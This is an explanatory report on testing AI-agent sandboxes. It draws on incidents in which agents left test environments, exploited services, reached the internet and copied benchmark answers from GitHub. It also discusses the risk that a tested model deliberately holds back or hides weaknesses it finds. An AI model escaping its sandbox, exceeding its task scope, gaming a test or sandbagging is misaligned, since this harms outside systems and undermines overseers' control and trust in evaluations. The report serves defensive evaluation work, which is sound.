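Frontier Security, an American research company, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had left its sandbox during a test. Irregular was not involved. Frontier ran the test independently with UK AISI's free sandbox software, and the model didn't try to breach other companies' websites (Insurance Journal, 2026). Moonshot didn't immediately comment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. UK AISI said that its tool had no inherent vulnerability and that the problem was how Frontier had configured it.

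According to Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, the sandbox blocked most sites but left GitHub reachable. Kimi K3 copied the benchmark's public repository and read the solutions. These details suggest something simpler than the breakout described in news reports. If Frontier had opened GitHub on purpose, the model used a permitted service; otherwise, the sandbox was misconfigured.

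An egress check could easily have missed this. A tester who tried one arbitrary address would probably have seen a block and concluded that the network was closed. The check had to include GitHub, where the benchmark's creators had published its solutions. A tester could have anticipated this by asking where an agent might find the answers to its task. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation targeted Hugging Face because they, too, were looking for answers. For any public benchmark, the sites that host its solutions should be among the first addresses a tester tries.

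### Tasks that agents couldn't solve as intended

Testing the tasks as well as the sandboxes might have reduced the number of escape attempts. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. UK AISI found that misconfigured prompts led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to real targets after having trouble reaching the simulated one.

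Before a run, a team can use a script to carry out the intended solution, as SandboxEscapeBench did for each of its scenarios. This would have exposed a faulty prompt or an unreachable target. It wouldn't have closed any opening in the sandbox, and it can't show whether an unsolved task is impossible or just very hard. UK AISI also saw agents misbehave in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Still, the check takes little work, and a team needs it anyway to get meaningful scores.

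### Incidents and tests compared

The table lists the stages of the OpenAI incident separately because they call for different tests. Confidence refers to whether the test would have revealed the opening, assuming someone had written the test and run it in the right place.

| Incident | Class of escape | Test that would have caught it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internet access from May 26 | Zero-day in a permitted service | Daily replay of the access that staff had noticed | Fairly high, until July 5 |
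| OpenAI, internet access on July 8 | Zero-day in a permitted service | Possibly a replay of the May access; a replay of the June compromise would have passed | Low |
| OpenAI, control of the surrounding VM on July 9 | Not disclosed | Unknown | None |
| OpenAI, container escape on July 19 | Disclosed flaw left unpatched | Kernel test or version check on the package service's machine | Fairly high, if the suite was current |
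| Irregular's environment (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) | Misconfiguration | Request to an outside server from every machine in the environment | High |
| UK AISI | None, as internet access was intended | No boundary test; a review of the written scope could have found the gap | High that boundary tests would have passed |
| Kimi K3 in Frontier Security's test | Misconfiguration or permitted service | Request to GitHub | High; low for a request to one arbitrary site |

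These are only four environments, and each became known because something went wrong. A team that finds an open connection and closes it before an evaluation has no incident to disclose. The cases therefore can't show what share of failures a suite prevents, or how often simple misconfigurations occur compared with zero-days.

Most of the evidence also comes from the organizations involved, which have reputations to protect, and early accounts can change. OpenAI's July 21 post described agents moving from machine to machine until they found one with internet access. In the technical report, the agents reach the internet through the package service itself. A test of each machine's own internet connection might have caught the first route but not the second. In the Kimi K3 case, UK AISI complained that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims.

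All the confidence ratings are judgments made in hindsight, because nobody has published a run of these tests on the environments as they were at the time. Such a run looks feasible for the most disputed row. OpenAI has already worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws, so it could rebuild the package service as it was on July 7 and replay the requests from May.

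## How agent evaluators use escape tests before and during a run

Since the summer's incidents, the companies involved have published new rules and plans for checking sandboxes. They want to check more often and have AI models do part of the testing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a fixed list of known escapes that every sandbox must block, but a team would struggle to follow some of their rules without one.

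### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows internally.

By default, a cybersecurity evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The partner keeps the access keys outside the sandbox and verifies this configuration before every evaluation. Before the evaluation, the model under test also looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analyzing its configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out. People closely supervise this escape test, which runs offline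 and ideally inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic advises partners to test at length, since an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs. If a model escapes in 1 run in 1,000, then 50 test runs would have about a 5% chance of revealing the problem, but an evaluation of 5,000 runs would have a 99% chance of at least one escape.

Partners should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and then finds a connection, it may decide that the systems it reaches are simulated. Anthropic thinks this false statement may have had that effect in its own incidents.

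After the incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In the evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic doesn't say how many misconfigurations it found, but each could become a test in a fixed suite.

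Anthropic had been using its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, months before the July disclosures. But it says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. Even a thorough search provides no evidence about environments it didn't include.

### Plans at OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI

OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly. The tests will cover software components, configuration and supporting services, one of which agents escaped through in the July incident. OpenAI also wants agents to red-team its systems continuously, meaning to simulate attacks on them. For now, its existing security teams are making the initial assessments, so this part is still mostly a plan.

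OpenAI is also adding automated probers that regularly check whether its controls are working. The probers seem closest to a known-escape suite, although OpenAI doesn't say what they will try. High-risk code now has to run in VM-based sandboxes behind two separate layers of network control. A tester should check each layer with the other switched off, using a disposable copy of the setup.

Irregular proposes to review and revalidate evaluations before each run, and to do so continuously, because somebody may register a real domain that matches a fictional target at any time. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A fixed suite of known escapes would fit into that window. A long search for unknown escapes would hardly fit, but the team could do it earlier, when it builds the environment. Irregular also promised an open white paper on best practices, which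 doesn't seem to have appeared as of early December 2026.

At UK AISI, senior owners and technical leads weigh the risks of each evaluation and choose a level of isolation for its sandbox. UK AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, adopt its sandbox software. Teams that choose isolation levels this way need a list of required tests for each level, because a sandbox for routine coding tasks may properly allow connections that a cybersecurity evaluation forbids.

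### Government guidance since August

On October 16, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating highly capable agents. The agencies want operators to design controls assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

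Under voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, operators should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They should use AI for this only where its out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems, according to a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Senior leaders should approve the start of a training run or evaluation. One risk assessment can cover several runs, so the guidance is less demanding here than Irregular's proposal.

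After an incident, the agencies want operators to rebuild from verified copies and confirm that monitors, network allowlists and shutdown controls work. Operators should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Such a replay is in effect a known-escape suite with one test. It is a sensible minimum, but it probably wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet after the July restart.

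MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident response guide and convene a group on agent monitoring and containment. There still appears to be no official list of escapes that a sandbox must block.

### When to run which tests

One evaluation can include thousands of runs, and using the full suite before each one would be impractical because some tests crash the machine. A team can divide the tests by how disruptive they are.

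| Event | Tests | Where to run them |
|---|---|---|
| New build of the sandbox | Full suite | Disposable copy |
| Start of an evaluation | Configuration checks and requests to forbidden addresses | Every machine the agent can use or take over |
| Change to the kernel, runtime, image, mounts or network rules | Full suite | Disposable copy that includes the change |
| New advisory for a component in use | Version check the same day, then a new escape test | Version check on all affected machines, including supporting services; escape test on a copy |
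| Long evaluation in progress | Repeated requests to forbidden addresses | Separate sandbox under the same network rules |
| Restart after an incident | Replay of the incident, then the full suite | Copy of the rebuilt environment |

A team can rely on tests of a copy only if the copy matches the machines in use. In a large cluster, some hosts may have an older kernel than others, so the team should compare each host's versions and settings with those of the copy.

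When a new security advisory appears, the suite does not yet have a test for the vulnerability. Until it does, the team can check whether the sandbox uses an affected version of the software, though this is an imperfect substitute. If no fix exists, the team can switch off the affected feature or postpone the evaluation.

Evaluators need to run tests during an evaluation because agents can change their environment. In June, agents at OpenAI became administrators of the package service and then installed plugins that let them run commands on it. The service could have passed every test and become exploitable a few hours later.

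### What a failure should trigger

If a test escapes before an evaluation, the system should automatically refuse to start the evaluation. If a test escapes during an evaluation, the team should pause every run that depends on the failed layer and save the logs and machine state. The team then has to work out which earlier runs used the same configuration.

The last step, identifying which earlier runs were affected, is often the hardest. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty setup three months later could tell a customer which runs it had affected. It suggests that each evaluation leave a "receipt", modeled on records that show which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. Without one, a team that finds an opening in its sandbox in December can't tell which of October's results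 to distrust.

Automatically blocking the start of a run matters because people under time pressure dismiss warnings. OpenAI's on-call staff let the June evaluation continue after an alert. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

OpenAI has reversed its default for the most severe monitoring alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule would suit escape tests, whose results are usually clearer than a suspicious transcript.

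The other verdicts call for milder responses. An inconclusive test should delay the start until someone reruns it. If something other than the intended control blocked the attack, the evaluation could go ahead with a deadline for fixing the weakness, as long as whatever blocked the attack will stay in place throughout the run. A test that often fails when nothing is wrong needs repair, because staff who regularly override one test will find it easier to override the others.

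### Slower searches and live monitoring

Slower methods can supplement a fixed suite. Agents can search each major build for new escapes, and human specialists can examine designs that the agents have already attacked. Fuzzing suits components that run for years, such as a hypervisor's simulated devices. Outside auditors can look for mistaken assumptions that the team shares, such as the belief among Irregular's customers that a connection was closed.

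Monitoring also covers activity that uses access the agent was given, which no boundary test would flag. UK AISI, for example, had deliberately given its agents internet access. On July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

When Anthropic's new monitor detects an agent aggressively probing or trying to escape, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI is judging in hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

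Monitoring is difficult in cybersecurity evaluations because the models are supposed to attack things. Irregular reports that existing tools flag most of the models' legitimate attacks as problems, so Anthropic wants partners to give the monitor the scope of each exercise. An escape suite can also test the monitor if the team checks whether each attempt raised an alert, including the attempts that the sandbox blocked.

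### The tested model as tester

Having the tested model probe its own sandbox checks the sandbox against the same model it must contain. A weaker tester could miss an opening that the model will later find. But if the model reports that it found nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may not have tried very hard.

In the transcripts that Marchand and colleagues studied, GPT-5.2 refused only 4 of 18 tasks in its first reply, and most of its refusals came later in a run. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, stopped before using up its tokens in 80% of its failed runs, and GPT-5-mini did so in 67%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never stopped early. A team that read only the first reply and the final result would treat all of these failures the same.

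A model might also hold back deliberately, for example if it intended to use an opening later. Counting refusals wouldn't expose this, because the transcript could look as if the model had tried to escape and failed.

The team can plant a weakness in some of the trial sandboxes without telling the model. If the model doesn't report a planted weakness that it has exploited elsewhere, its other reports deserve little trust. A report of the planted weakness is less informative, since the model may recognize it as a test and report only that one. Adding a second model from another developer would help, because it is less likely to miss or withhold the same weaknesses.

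The scripts in a fixed suite attempt the same escapes even if the tested model refuses, gives up or conceals what it can do. This may be the best reason to keep running the suite even when an agent can find every escape in it.

### Public and private tests

UK AISI limits the public release of SandboxEscapeBench to known classes of vulnerability and keeps a private set for its own evaluations, citing security and the integrity of evaluations. The benchmark tests agents, but anyone who builds a suite to test sandboxes faces a similar choice about what to publish.

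Anyone can rerun a public test, repeat its positive control and report mistakes in it. But an operator can also tune a sandbox to pass the test. For example, blocking the particular file name that a script uses would produce a pass without fixing the weakness.

Private tests make it harder to tune a sandbox to pass them, but outsiders have to trust that the tests work and are up to date. The tests also become less private with use, because when an evaluator runs one on another company's machines, that company can record the attack.

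A reasonable compromise is to run the public tests on every build and a smaller private set occasionally. Someone other than the team that configures the sandbox should run the private set. If a sandbox blocks all 40 public tests but only 7 of 10 private tests of the same kinds, somebody has probably tuned it to the public tests. The private set's owner can publish tests when retiring them, so that others can check the earlier results. A test for an unfixed flaw should stay private until a fix is available, but the owner should report the flaw to the software's maintainers immediately.

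### Live exploits in the pipeline

To test frequently, the team has to store working exploits where automated systems can run them. An agent that found them would have a set of tested attacks. If the results were stored in the same place, the agent would also know which attacks worked on its own sandbox. At OpenAI, agents shared commands and credentials through the package service, so one carelessly stored copy of the exploits could reach many agents.

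The team should therefore keep the exploits out of the sandbox image and out of any service that agents can read. It can run them on a copy of the sandbox that has no agents in it, then destroy the copy. Only the people who fix failures need to see the detailed results.

Configuration checks are safe on live machines, and requests to forbidden addresses are nearly as safe if they go to a server the tester controls and carry no real data. Only the attack tests need careful handling, and testers can leave those until there is a new build or another change.

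Regular tests also set off alarms, which staff may learn to ignore, but switching the monitors off during tests would be worse. The team can instead record each planned attempt in advance and match the alerts to that record afterwards.

### What a single score hides

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, first published in March 2026, attempts to grade sandboxes. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. The layers are compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes the taxonomy.

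| Strength | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The sandboxed program can ignore the limit |
| 2 | The program can't bypass the limit from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit and it can't be undone |
| 4 | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

The taxonomy keeps the seven scores separate because sandboxes with the same average can protect against different threats. Suppose one sandbox scores 4, 2, 4, 0, 0, 2 and 2, in the order above, and another scores 2 on every layer. Both average 2. The first is much harder to break out of by attacking the kernel, but its network is open and its credentials are exposed. Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox addresses data theft only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2, so the first fails and the second passes. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*,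 by georgebuilds, calls a strong VM with an open network and raw credentials the most common setup and "a false sense of security".

The seven scores don't measure whether the software is up to date. A container would seem to get a 3 for compute isolation whether its kernel is patched or has a published escape, because the scale rates the type of mechanism. A known-escape suite could distinguish the two cases, but it wouldn't reveal that a network rule depends on a setting that an operator could change by accident.

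Mechanisms of the same type can also differ greatly in quality. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A product may therefore score points for having a list that provides little protection.

The taxonomy's rule for combining products also seems too generous. For each layer, it gives a combination the highest score that any of its products earned. This assumes that adding a product never opens a new escape route, but adding the package service at OpenAI did.

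Most of the scores for the 26 listed products come from documentation, not hands-on testing. The project identifies which scores are unverified and provides a probe for checking them on a real sandbox. Until the probe is widely used, the scores are better for deciding what to test than for choosing a product. TechRadar's columnist also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails and doesn't measure how quickly an alert reaches a person.

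### A model report

A useful report lets a reader see what the team tested and when the result stops applying. The entries below describe an invented sandbox.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Build 214, a container inside a microVM; exact versions of both kernels, the hypervisor and the container runtime; processor model; all mounts and network rules |
| Test | December 1, 2026; suite version 31, with 40 tests |
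| Excluded as not applicable | 9 tests, of which 6 target graphics drivers and 3 target cluster software; the build has neither |
| Positive controls | Succeeded for 27 of the 31 applicable tests |
| Effort on unknown attacks | 60 supervised attempts by the tested model, 56 of them completed, with up to 20 million tokens each; three days' work by a specialist; no escape found |
| Check on the tester | In separate trials, the model found 3 of 4 planted weaknesses |
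| Approval | Name of the person who accepted the remaining risk, and the reasons |
| Expiry | Any change to the system, a relevant advisory, or December 15, whichever comes first |

The report should also include the verdicts for each class of escape. The suite contains no zero-days, so only the entry on unknown attacks applies to them.

| Class | Applicable tests | Blocked by the intended control | Of those, with a working positive control | Blocked by something else | Inconclusive | Escaped |
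|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosed flaw | 12 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Permitted service | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 28 | 25 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With these results, an evaluator can write, "On December 1, the intended controls in build 214 blocked 28 of the 31 known escapes that applied to it, and 25 of those 28 tests had worked on a vulnerable system." The results don't justify writing, "The sandbox passed all 40 escape tests, so the model can't get out," because nine of the tests were irrelevant, one was inconclusive, and the tests don't cover every possible attack.

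If the 56 completed attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate is about 5% per attempt. It would still be an overclaim to say "There is less than a 5% chance that the model will escape during the evaluation," because an evaluation can include many attempts. In an evaluation of 2,000 runs, even a rate of 0.1% would produce two escapes on average.

Companies' public statements need the same scrutiny. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, says that none of the company's offensive agents have escaped their sandboxes in extensive testing. How much evidence that statement provides depends on how many independent attempts the agents made.

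The team with build 214 shouldn't start its evaluation yet. It first has to rerun the inconclusive test and set a deadline for a proper fix for the two attacks that failed for other reasons. It also has to explain why the model missed one of the four planted weaknesses, because the 56 attempts are weaker evidence if the model had stopped trying.
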